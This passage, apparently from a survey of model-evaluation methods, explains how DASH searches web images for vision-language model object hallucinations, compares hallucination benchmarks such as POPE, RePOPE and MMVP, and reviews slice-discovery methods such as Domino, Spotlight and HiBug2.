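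The program discards every photograph in which the detector's confidence for the object exceeds 0.1. It asks the VLM about the rest and keeps those that get a "yes". Augustin and colleagues call this round "exploration".

One misleading photograph may be a fluke, so a second round, called exploitation, checks whether the error recurs. For each surviving photograph, the program retrieves 50 similar ones and applies the same two filters. It then merges groups of similar photographs into clusters of real photographs that all lead the VLM to report the same absent object.

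Duplicate images in web collections could easily distort the second round. Augustin and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 30 per cent of LAION's images are duplicates. If a search returned 50 copies of one misleading photograph, resized or cropped differently, a single error would look systematic. The program therefore measures similarity with DreamSim, a network designed to imitate human judgements of likeness, and removes near-duplicates that score above 0.9. It also uses DreamSim to determine which clusters to merge. The number of clusters depends on the chosen thresholds, so it isn't a count of separate flaws.

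### What the search found for "dam"

The results for "dam" on LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna show how the variants differ. DASH-LLM found 84 photographs in four clusters, all of natural waterfalls and other water surfaces. This is to be expected, since the language model was asked to describe things that go with dams. These photographs resemble the case of the fork and the carbonara. Water is weak evidence for a dam, but a person looking at a natural waterfall would still answer "no".

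DASH-OPT found 186 photographs in ten clusters. Some again showed waterfalls and water, while others showed orange leaves, cartoon frogs, cartoon dinosaurs, bare feet or a park bench. The images without water are clearer examples of natural adversarial features, since a bare foot is not evidence of a dam, but they are also harder to explain.

The same contrast appears for other objects. DASH-LLM found that PaliGemma reports a fireboat in photographs of water cannons and a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in photographs of mountainsides. DASH-OPT found that the model reports a leopard in photographs of beads and a bathtub in photographs of bath bombs. The leopard query began as a description of cracks in a rock, and the beads appeared during optimization.

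Augustin and colleagues suggested causes for a few clusters. Several mountains and ridges in the United States have "Ptarmigan" in their names, so PaliGemma may have learned from captions to connect the word with mountains in general. The photographs they checked showed other mountains. For the bead cluster, they noted that "leopard beads" exist, although the beads in the cluster were a different kind. These explanations are plausible but untested. *Symbal* (2026), which presents a method for finding systematic errors in model-written captions, gives a related reason to examine captions. If a dataset repeatedly pairs a false statement with a visual feature, models trained on it are likely to learn the connection.

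The clusters also don't show which part of a photograph causes the error, a general limitation of using whole photographs. In the cluster of orange leaves, the cause might be the colour, the leaves or the sunlight.

### How much the optimization adds

| Model searched | Images, DASH-LLM | Images, DASH-OPT | Clusters, DASH-LLM | Clusters, DASH-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 | 1,892 | 3,895 |
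| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 | 252,000 | 3,632 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 | 133,800 | 2,001 | 3,229 |

In total there are about 950,000 images in some 19,000 clusters. Many clusters overlap, because both variants often find the same error, as they did with water and dams, and different models can share an error. The totals show that the failures are more than a few isolated cases, but they don't measure how often the models hallucinate in normal use, because the program searched specifically for failures.

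The two variants allow an unusually direct comparison of searching with and without synthetic images, because they start from the same descriptions, send the same number of queries to the same collection and apply the same filters. The search with optimized pictures found 2.2 times as many images as the search without them for PaliGemma, 1.6 times as many for the Vicuna version and 1.7 times as many for the Mistral version. A search without synthetic images can thus find many failures, but a search with them finds more, including some that a language model would be unlikely to guess.

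However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of optimization, because DASH-LLM searches with text and DASH-OPT with pictures. A picture specifies colours and composition that a sentence leaves out, and CLIP may match pictures to pictures better than it matches text to pictures. A third variant that searched with the generated pictures before any optimization would have separated the two effects, but Augustin and colleagues did not report one. They also did not give the variants equal amounts of computing. DASH-LLM could have tried many more than 50 descriptions in the 11 days that the optimization takes, and some of the extra ones would presumably have succeeded.

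Augustin and colleagues also measured how far the successful photographs were from the nearest original description in CLIP's embedding space. DASH-OPT's photographs were further away, which the team took as evidence of a wider search. But DASH-LLM retrieves photographs by their closeness to the descriptions, which accounts for part of the difference. The named clusters, such as the beads, are better evidence that DASH-OPT searched more widely.

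The photographs that DASH-OPT found for PaliGemma fooled other models less often than those from DASH-LLM, another sign that the optimization finds errors specific to one model. Of the DASH-OPT photographs, 43 per cent also fooled LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna and 23 per cent fooled the Mistral version, compared with 49 and 31 per cent of the DASH-LLM photographs.

### Why the size of the collection matters

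To see whether a smaller collection would have been enough, Augustin and colleagues took photographs that DASH had found for PaliGemma and looked for the most similar ones among about 80,000 images from COCO and 1.7 million from Objects365.

None of the similar photographs shown caused an error. PaliGemma wrongly reported an apple in web photographs of colourful wellington boots, for example, and a sausage in web photographs of baobab trees. Objects365 has plenty of trees, but they were not similar enough to baobabs to cause the error. The comparison covers only selected examples, but it suggests that a researcher could test a model thoroughly on a million photographs and still miss errors that a user would run into.

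The models also made more of these errors with rare objects. For the least common objects in the Open Images dataset, DASH found about 500 photographs per object for PaliGemma, and fewer for more common objects. PaliGemma had trained on Open Images with a very similar question, so the simplest explanation is that it had seen too few examples of the rare objects to learn what they look like. However, the LLaVA-NeXT models showed the same pattern, and they had not trained on that dataset.

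Augustin and colleagues acknowledged that even a collection of five billion images contains too few similar photographs of some scenes to form a cluster, so the program would treat a real weakness as an isolated error.

### Checking that the object is absent

An apparent hallucination may be a correct answer if the object is in the photograph and the detector missed it. To check for this, Augustin and colleagues inspected ten photographs for each of the 380 objects, all from the DASH-OPT search on PaliGemma. The object was visible in 5.2 per cent of them, and another 7.8 per cent were ambiguous. For example, it is hard to tell whether a flat surface seen in close-up belongs to a coffee table.

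These percentages weight every object equally, although some objects have many more photographs than others, so the error rate over all 221,700 images could be higher or lower. Most of the mistakes involved a few objects. The detector didn't count trucks and vans as cars, and it missed plush mice, painted eggs and some clearly visible taps. Grouping photographs into clusters can't remove such mistakes. If a detector regularly overlooks plush mice, the photographs of them will form a cluster that looks like a systematic hallucination of mice.

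Datasets with human labels have the same problem, and sometimes a worse one. POPE, a popular benchmark, tests whether VLMs can tell if a named object is in a COCO photograph. PaliGemma answered "yes" to 137 of the 4,500 questions about objects labelled absent. Augustin and colleagues checked these 137 photographs and found that 35 did contain the object and 31 were ambiguous. The 35 wrong labels are less than 1 per cent of the 4,500 but more than a quarter of the apparent errors.

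This happens because a good model disagrees with the label when either the model or the label is wrong. As models improve, their own errors become rarer but wrong labels don't. Suppose a better model made only a third of PaliGemma's 71 clear errors on POPE and gave the same answers to the other 66 photographs. Wrong labels would then account for 39 per cent of its apparent errors instead of 26. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) similarly warns that many of the VLM failures collected for training are not errors by the model.

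DASH reduces the problem by rejecting photographs even when the detector finds the object with only low confidence. This also discards genuine failures. Augustin and colleagues thought this might become a limitation with the most advanced VLMs, presumably because such models err mainly on photographs where a detector would also be uncertain.

### Whether the errors carry over

The program collected photographs that produced a "yes" to one question. When Augustin and colleagues tried 11 other wordings, the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT still answered "yes" to 82.3 per cent of its photographs on average, and the Mistral version to 78.9 per cent. PaliGemma's average was lower, at 71.6 per cent, and varied much more between wordings. It fell to about 31 per cent for "Is [the object] in the image?", which resembles a question from its training. That training apparently made PaliGemma less likely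 to answer "yes" wrongly to one form of question, but not to the others. A diagnosis such as "PaliGemma mistakes beads for leopards" should therefore include the question.

They also tested the photographs on models that the search had not targeted. The middle column of the table gives the share of photographs found for other models to which each VLM also answered "yes", and the last column gives its share of "yes" answers when the object was present.

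| Model | Fooled by others' photographs (%) | "Yes" when the object is present (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP encoder | 60 | 83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 56 | 87 |
| Prismatic with SigLIP encoder | 43 | 77 |
| PaliGemma | 35 | 81 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 31 | 83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Llama | 31 | 81 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 19 | 85 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 18 | 85 |
| Llama 3.2-VL | 11 | 80 |

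The last column matters because a model could avoid every hallucination by always answering "no". The two Prismatic models use the same language model but different image encoders. The one with SigLIP was fooled less often but also recognized fewer real objects. The larger Qwen2-VL recognized as many real objects as the smaller one and was fooled very slightly less often. Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL clearly did better than the older models, so many of the older models' errors were not inherent in VLMs.

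Models with a CLIP encoder may have done badly partly because CLIP had selected the photographs. But the photographs found for PaliGemma, which uses SigLIP, also fooled the CLIP version of Prismatic more often than the SigLIP version.

### DASH-B and newer models

To make a lasting test from these results, Augustin and colleagues took the photographs that fooled both the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. Two people confirmed for 70 objects that the object was absent, which left 1,341 photographs. They added an equal number that did contain the objects and called the benchmark DASH-B. (Their paper gives the total as 2,642, but twice 1,341 is 2,682, the number on the project page for *DASH*.)

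Because half the photographs contain the object, a model that always answers "yes" scores 50 per cent. GPT-4o-mini scored highest of the models tested, at 86.3 per cent. It recognized 95.7 per cent of the objects that were present but also answered "yes" for 23 per cent of the absent ones. Most open models did far worse on absent objects than on present ones. Ovis2-8B, for instance, recognized 98 per cent of the objects that were present but correctly answered "no" for only 44.8 per cent of the photographs without the object. The paper gives PaliGemma's overall score as 62.0 per cent in one place and 56.4 per cent in another. The two sets of figures agree on absent objects but not on present ones.

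In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since tested newer models on DASH, POPE and RePOPE. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled POPE's photographs to create the corrected version, *RePOPE*. They found that label errors were more common in some parts of POPE than in others, and that correcting them noticeably changed the ranking of models.

| Model | POPE (%) | RePOPE (%) | DASH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
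| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion parameters | 88.2 | 92.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 86.4 | 92.4 | 74.6 |
| InternVL-3.5, 8 billion | 88.6 | 91.5 | 68.3 |
| InternVL-3.5, 14 billion | 89.5 | 91.8 | 55.8 |

Correcting the labels moves Qwen2.5-VL from last place to first, although the models' scores on RePOPE are nearly equal. Their scores on the retrieved photographs differ widely, and the model with the highest POPE score does worst. It scores 55.8 per cent, which is not much better than always answering "yes". Augustin and colleagues measured 71.7 per cent for InternVL2.5-8B, an older and smaller relative, though the two groups may have run the tests differently. Newer and larger open models are evidently not always better at this task.

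These models are all fairly small, and the published DASH-B scores do not include the frontier models of 2026, which could score much higher. As with ImageNet-A, the difficulty of the photographs depends on the models used to select them.

### Starting from a feature or from a person's idea

Retrieval can also start from a component of a network's internal representation. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for misleading features of ImageNet classes. They split a network's representation into components using principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in which lists of numbers vary, and made visualizations to see what each component responded to. For a class such as "hummingbird", a component might respond to the bird or to something that often appears beside it.

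A component of the second kind is only a hypothesis, as in the hand-designed copy/paste attacks. Neuhaus and colleagues tested such hypotheses on photographs that showed the suspected feature but not the object, with nothing pasted in, and checked whether the classifier still predicted the class. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, covers 100 classes, which Augustin and colleagues later included in their 380 objects. Researchers can use the dataset to measure how strongly any ImageNet classifier relies on these features.

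This method gives a better idea than DASH does of why the photographs fool the classifier, because the search begins with a named feature. Other things in the photographs could still matter, however, and the method looks for only one kind of flaw, in which something that usually appears with an object is enough to trigger the object's label. A search that started with leopards would probably not find beads unless a component for leopards happened to respond to them.

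*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) presents AdaVision, in which a user steers retrieval from LAION-5B, the predecessor of ReLAION-5B. The user describes a topic in words, and the program retrieves matching photographs. Once some of them cause errors, the program combines the description with those photographs to form the next query. For example, a user who starts with dams in fog and gets failures mainly on stone dams will then see more stone dams, even without having noticed the connection.

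In 100 retrievals for each of 12 topics, AdaVision's adaptive retrieval found significantly more failures than a version that always used the original description, because it quickly found others once it had a few. The second round of DASH also relies on the tendency of failures to have other failures near them. In user studies, AdaVision helped people find coherent groups of errors more effectively than an interactive CLIP search did.

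A person can notice that a photograph does contain the object, or that a group of failures has no clear theme, and change the search. But people also start from their own expectations, so they would probably try waterfalls when looking for images mistaken for dams, and probably not bare feet. AdaVision resembles DASH-LLM in this respect, though DASH-LLM's expectations come from a language model.

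### Photographs that CLIP cannot tell apart

All these searches are limited by their embeddings. CLIP can give nearly the same embedding to two photographs that a person would immediately tell apart, for example because a dog faces left in one and right in the other. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) uses this weakness to find test images. It looks for pairs of photographs whose embeddings are similar in CLIP but not in DINOv2, another network that produces image embeddings. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) gives the thresholds as a cosine similarity above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2.

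People then looked at each of these "CLIP-blind" pairs, worked out the difference and wrote a question about it, producing a 300-question benchmark called MMVP. Most open VLMs at the time used CLIP as their image encoder, so their language models received almost the same numbers for both photographs and had little basis for giving different answers. All the tested models, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, had trouble with these questions.

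A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both photographs in a pair. If each question has two possible answers, guessing gets half the questions right but only a quarter of the pairs. Xiao and colleagues reported MMVP scores of 76.7 to 78.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5. The much weaker LLaVA-NeXT's score of 65 per cent suggests that these figures count single questions, which would make them less impressive than the same scores for pairs.

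*NaturalBench* (2024) also uses pairs. It asks each question about two photographs that have different answers, so a model that always gives the same answer, or guesses from the wording, can't be right about both. CLIP and ChatGPT helped produce the questions from existing collections of captioned images, and people checked the 10,000 resulting samples. Among the 55 models tested, even GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024 were 50 to 70 points behind people, who scored above 90 per cent. Many models tended to choose the same answer whatever the photograph showed. The newer models that Xiao and colleagues tested scored between 30.4 and 34.1 per cent, which is in the range that the earlier gap implies, so progress among small open models seems to have been slow.

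The pairs in MMVP come from a disagreement between two networks, while DASH looks for photographs with high CLIP similarity to a known failure. DASH's method suits errors that depend on the general content of a scene, such as beads or mountains, better than it suits others. For example, if a VLM failed only when a dog faced left, CLIP would return dogs facing both ways, and the VLM would fail on about half of them. DASH would still record the failures, but its clusters might not show that direction mattered, so a user might conclude that the model has trouble with dogs.

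Adding a second network helps only where it distinguishes images that the first does not. DASH clusters images with DreamSim, which builds on both CLIP and DINO embeddings and so may separate some photographs that CLIP alone would not. But DASH applies DreamSim only to images that CLIP has already retrieved.

### Searching over sources and questions

Work from 2026 extends the search in other directions. The developers of a small VLM for phones and similar devices describe one approach in *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026). Their program draws images from several sources and keeps track of how often the model fails on each. It chooses source $s$ with probability

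$$p_s \propto \frac{\epsilon}{|S|} + (1 - \epsilon)\,\hat{r}_s$$

where $|S|$ is the number of sources, $\hat{r}_s$ the failure rate so far and $\epsilon$ is 0.35. Suppose there are four sources with failure rates of 40, 10, 10 and 0 per cent. The program then draws about 47 per cent of its images from the first, 21 per cent from each of the next two and 12 per cent from the last. It concentrates on images that cause trouble but keeps checking the others, in case it has overlooked something.

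After each round, a larger "teacher" model groups the new failures and rewrites a catalogue of weaknesses. Over several rounds, the program rewrote all of the developers' initial hypotheses and found failures in categories that none of those hypotheses covered, such as refusals to answer and garbled arithmetic. A search like DASH would miss these because it counts only a wrong "yes" as a failure.

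Other researchers vary the question. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that people who look for failures by hand tend to notice prominent objects and overlook subtle details. They train a model to ask questions that a VLM gets wrong. This model adapts its questions to the VLM's earlier answers, and no person has to guess the weakness in advance.

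Xiao and colleagues showed that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on the question even when the photographs stay the same. They asked InternVL-3.5-14B about things that were not in the picture, and made the questions more detailed in seven steps. The simplest asked about a single absent object. The longer ones described several objects, attributes and relations, with only one detail wrong. On one set of 320 photographs, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to about 20 per cent. Many photographs that cause no error when the question is "Can you see a dam in this image?" would therefore cause one if the question were more detailed.

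## Slice discovery: grouping the errors a model already makes

A developer who has tested a model on labelled photographs already has failures to study and may not need to search the web for more. A classifier that gets 70 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs right makes 15,000 errors, too many to examine one at a time. Slice discovery methods sort the photographs into groups so that a person can see what kinds the model gets wrong.

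### What counts as a slice

A slice is a subset of a dataset whose members share a describable property, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without chest drains. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, and some models trained to detect the condition relied on them. The models often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. A good average accuracy can hide a model's poor results on a slice like this.

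Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, made two demands on the slices that an algorithm discovers. The first is that the model underperforms on them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X), Y) \mid S = 1\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X), Y) \mid S = 0\big] - \epsilon$$

Here $h(X)$ is the model's output for an image $X$, $Y$ is the correct label, $\ell$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, and $S$ is 1 for images in the slice and 0 for the rest. If $\epsilon$ is 10 percentage points and the model gets 90 per cent of the other images right, it must get fewer than 80 per cent of the slice right. The slice must also be coherent, meaning that its images share something a person can recognize and name.

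It is hard to find a coherent group of images on which the model performs poorly when nobody has labelled the property that matters. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy. The set of all errors has an accuracy of zero, but its images may have nothing else in common, while photographs of sheep form a coherent group that the model may classify well.

### Grouping by appearance and grouping by error

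Most methods embed the labelled images, group the embeddings taking the model's errors into account, and then describe each group in words or leave the description to a person. The grouping has to account for the errors because the most obvious visual groups may be unrelated to them.

Suppose a test set has eight photographs labelled "sheep". Each photograph's embedding has two numbers, one that depends mainly on the background and one mainly on the sheep's distance. The classifier recognizes the near sheep and labels the distant ones "rock".

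| Photographs | Embedding | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 near sheep on grass | (0, 0) | sheep |
| 2 distant sheep on grass | (0, 2) | rock |
| 2 near sheep on a beach | (4, 0) | sheep |
| 2 distant sheep on a beach | (4, 2) | rock |

An ordinary clustering algorithm that makes two groups will separate grass from beach, because the embeddings differ more by background than by camera distance. The classifier gets half of each group wrong, so neither group has a higher error rate. Grouping by camera distance would put all four errors together, but the embeddings within each group would be less similar.

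Using only the errors causes a different problem. Suppose someone has also given the label "sheep" to a close-up of a rock on the beach. The classifier correctly answers "rock", but this counts as an error. An algorithm that grouped images only by label and prediction would put this picture with those of distant sheep, although it contains no sheep.

### How Domino balances the two

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced, represents ordinary photographs by their CLIP embeddings. It assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that each group has a typical embedding, a typical mix of labels and a typical mix of predictions. It then looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable, by maximizing

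$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

In this formula, $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its label, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction and $S_j$ is membership of group $j$. Within a group, the embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution around a centre. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much weight the labels and predictions get relative to appearance.

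The eight sheep illustrate the effect of $\gamma$. To keep the arithmetic short, fix the spread of each group at 1 and assign every picture wholly to one group. The embeddings then contribute minus half the sum of squared distances from the group centres, which is −4 for grouping by background and −16 for grouping by distance. Grouping by background gives each prediction a probability of one half within its group, so the eight predictions contribute $8\gamma \log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about $-5.5\gamma$. Grouping by distance gives every prediction a probability of 1, so the predictions contribute 0. The totals are about $-4 - 5.5\gamma$ for background and −16 for distance, so grouping by background has the higher total when $\gamma$ is below about 2.2, and grouping by distance does when it is above. Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma = 10$, and advised users to lower it if the slices look incoherent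 and to raise it if the model does well on them.

The formula scores groups the model gets right as highly as groups it gets wrong. Domino therefore fits 25 groups and returns only those in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels.

Domino then describes each slice by taking the average embedding of its images and subtracting the average for its most common class. It compares the result with the CLIP embeddings of a list of phrases and returns the phrase with the highest dot product. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for the distant sheep would probably be "sheep". Domino can only name properties that are on the list, which for ImageNet was "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia.

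### Testing Domino on known slices

To check whether a method finds the right slices, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings in which the model's weaknesses were known. Each setting had a dataset, a model trained on it and at least one labelled slice on which the model's accuracy was at least 10 points lower. Of these, 984 used photographs, 221 chest X-rays and 30 recordings of brain activity.

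They produced the weaknesses in three ways. In some settings they made a subclass rare, at 1 to 10 per cent of its class. In others they selected training images so that the label was correlated with something else, such as birds with sky, which tends to cause errors on images where one appears without the other. In the rest they gave some members of a subclass wrong labels.

Domino identified 36 per cent of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It still missed nearly two thirds of them, even though the model lost at least 10 points of accuracy on each.

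Eyuboglu and colleagues also varied parts of the method separately and measured precision-at-10, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the known one. On photographs with rare or mislabelled subclasses, Domino's way of grouping scored 0.639, about twice as high as the next-best method. In the settings with correlations, it did worse than a baseline that sorted the photographs by label and prediction. This makes sense, because if a model has learned that sky means "bird", the photographs it wrongly labels "bird" will mostly show sky. Correlations accounted for more than half of the photographic settings, so a developer who suspects one may want to try this simple sorting first.

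For classifiers trained on photographs, CLIP embeddings and those of BiT, a network trained only on images, gave equally good slices. Both scored nearly 15 points higher than the tested classifier's own embeddings. CLIP's link between images and text was evidently not necessary for the grouping here, but Domino needs it to write descriptions.

Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that Domino generated the slice's exact name in 35 per cent of settings. In the detailed results, which cover only photographs and count synonyms as correct, Domino ranked the right name first for 34.7 per cent of rare slices, 41.0 per cent of correlation slices and 39.0 per cent of slices with wrong labels. The right name was among the top ten phrases about half the time or slightly more.

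### Regions and directions

Domino treats a slice as a cloud of similar images with a typical label and prediction. An earlier method by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, treats it as a single region in the model's own final layer where the error is high. Each image gets a weight that is 1 at the centre of the region and falls to 0 at its edge:

$$k_i = \max\big(1 - \tau \|x_i - \mu\|^2,\ 0\big)$$

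The program moves the centre $\mu$ and changes the size, through $\tau$, to maximize the weighted average of the model's loss. The weights must add up to at least a set minimum, usually 2 per cent of the dataset for images. Without this minimum, the best region would contain only the image with the highest loss. To find further regions, the program reduces the losses of images it has already covered and searches again.

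A region can include several classes, which helps when the model confuses a family of related classes. On ImageNet, Spotlight found regions of people at work, tools, and green plants, often with an animal hidden among the plants. On a face classifier, its regions included profile views, young children, and shadowed or partly hidden faces. The photographs with the highest individual losses shared no such theme, and one of them, labeled "pizza", showed a squirrel holding a piece of pizza.

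Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, assumed that the errors in a class lie toward one end of a line. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the images that the model got right from those it got wrong. This gives a flat boundary, and the direction at right angles to it runs from easy images to hard ones. The program describes the hard end by comparing a specific caption $c$ with a general one $r$, such as "a photo of a person", and choosing captions for which the difference

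$$\hat{c} = \frac{c - r}{\|c - r\|_2}$$

points most strongly toward the errors.

They tested this on a model that classifies faces as old or young, trained on data in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33 per cent of the dataset but 89 per cent of the images the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, they made one subclass rare in each of 20 classes, for example by removing most of the beavers from "aquatic mammals". The top caption named the rare subclass in 80 per cent of cases, although the program only had to choose among the subclasses of that class.

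The linear classifier's accuracy on new images also indicates whether the errors follow a consistent pattern, which a method that always returns clusters does not show directly. But one direction per class is a strong restriction. If a model fails on both very dark and very bright photographs, the errors lie at opposite ends of the brightness range, and no flat boundary can separate them from the successes in the middle.

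Jain and colleagues chose CLIP because the model being studied may memorize the few old women in its training set. It may then embed new photographs of old women differently, so that photographs of old women are no longer close together. This is also a reason not to use the model's own layer, as Spotlight does. Domino's tests support this, except that the model's own embeddings did nearly as well on correlations, plausibly because a model that relies on sky to recognize birds has to represent sky.

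PlaneSpot, a method by Plumb and colleagues, is closer to Domino. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) explains that both methods use the model's errors when they cluster embeddings, but with different embeddings and clustering algorithms. PlaneSpot therefore also assumes that a slice is a cluster.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Johnson and colleagues compared Domino and PlaneSpot by asking people to use them. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognize objects in COCO photographs, without planting any flaws. They then took four slices from each method for each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). As a naive baseline, they added groups of randomly chosen photographs in which the model had missed the object.

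The 15 participants were all computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each looked at the top 20 photographs in each of 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced the groups. For every group, they wrote a hypothesis about where the model underperforms, marked the photographs that fitted it, and rated how hard the group was to describe.

To test each hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find photographs of the object that might match the description, then selected up to 40 that did. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a general sample of photographs of the object. They left out 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each.

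| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses (%) | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73 | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino evidently helped, but more than a quarter of the testable hypotheses it led to were wrong. PlaneSpot's slices matched people's descriptions as well as Domino's did, but only about half of the resulting hypotheses were correct.

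In general, the number of photographs that fitted a hypothesis had almost no correlation with whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60 per cent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 per cent for Domino and PlaneSpot overall. Earlier researchers often judged slices by coherence, so their evaluations may be weak evidence of whether the slices are informative.

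Johnson and colleagues suggested that searching for errors causes the problem. Suppose a model misses 10% of giraffes in general, and also misses 10 of the 100 photographs of giraffes at dusk in a test set. A method that favours errors could return those 10 along with 10 dusk photographs the model got right. The model would be wrong on half of the returned photographs, even though it is no worse at dusk than at any other time. A person can discover this only by checking other photographs of giraffes at dusk.

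People also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three participants saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30 per cent of the slices, they gave three different descriptions.

### Choosing the properties first

More recent methods often name the properties before forming groups, so the members of a slice share a describable property. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) argued in *HiBug2* that CLIP's embeddings mix many properties, which makes the resulting clusters hard to describe. They cited "a photo of setup by banana" as an example of the descriptions clustering methods had produced.

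HiBug2 uses a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. For each attribute, it lists possible values, called tags, and assigns one to every photograph. A slice is a combination of tags, such as "white fur, not holding anything, indoors". With 20 attributes of 4 tags each, there are 72,960 ways to combine tags from three attributes. To avoid checking them all, HiBug2 uses the fact that adding a condition can never increase the number of matching photographs. If fewer than ten photographs have white fur, it can skip every combination that includes white fur. This and other shortcuts made the search for combinations of four attributes about 510 times faster than checking each one.

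HiBug2 counts a combination as an error slice if performance on it is more than 0.2 below the model's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It found 1,086 error slices for a ResNet-18 on five ImageNet bear classes, including one of white teddy bears that the model tended to confuse with polar bears. It found 499 for CLIP, and between 2,014 and 11,357 for each of the object detectors and pose estimators.

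Many of these slices overlap, and some may be due to chance. If a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, a group of ten photographs chosen without regard to errors will contain five or more errors about 3 per cent of the time. Among 10,000 such groups, about 330 would look like error slices. Larger slices are less likely to arise by chance, and Chen and colleagues noted that a pattern seen in more photographs is more likely to recur. They also found that the worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86 per cent on average among four detectors, but by 31 per cent among three classifiers. The agreement among detectors suggests that those slices reflect real difficulties in the task, because chance errors would be unlikely to recur in all four.

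Tags cannot easily express relations. "Bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't specify what hides the bicycle, and no obvious tag means "a dumpster that looks like a truck". *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces tags with complete sentences, called hypotheses, and applies them to individual objects for detection and segmentation (which marks the exact pixels of each object). A language model generates some hypotheses from general knowledge, and others are derived from descriptions of regions in the dataset. A VLM then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis. The matching score $c$ is the VLM's softmax confidence in "yes" when the only other answer is "no".

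The method keeps a hypothesis if the detector's errors become more common as $c$ rises. It sorts the objects with a score above 0.5, fits a straight line within each of many small windows, and checks whether the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. This test is easy to pass. If a window held five objects with scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and only the last was an error, the slope would be 20. However, Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same results with a stricter rank-correlation test that corrected for testing many hypotheses.

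GH-ESD was evaluated on GESD, a new benchmark of about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, traffic and faces. Three computer-vision researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model and defined 42 types of failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these types. On the detection part of the benchmark, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for an adapted version of FACTS, another clustering method. It also needed far fewer slices. Its 102 hypotheses covered 90 per cent of the known failures, while HiBug2's 3,666 combinations covered 71 per cent. Of GH-ESD's hypotheses, 74 per cent were relevant, compared with 36 per cent of HiBug2's combinations.

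Gemini 2.5 Pro made those judgements of relevance and also wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses, so the judgements may have favoured GH-ESD. The benchmark is also easier than real use in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues replaced all model errors outside the known slices with correct answers, so other failures can't interfere with a method's search.

### Grouping errors by the concepts behind them

In all these methods, the descriptions come from something other than the model under test, such as CLIP or GPT. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then calculates the label from those predictions alone. An error in the label must therefore come from a wrongly predicted concept or from the way the model combines the concepts.

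CB-SLICE first measures how strongly each concept affects the output for misclassified images. If the model gives concept $i$ a probability of $\hat{c}_i$, the program sets the concept to absent and then to present, and records how far the class confidences $\hat{y}$ move each time:

$$T_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat{y})$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The program keeps the most influential concepts for each class and clusters the misclassified images by their scores for these concepts. Two extra terms favour groups whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. The program then describes each group by the concepts that would most alter its membership if changed.

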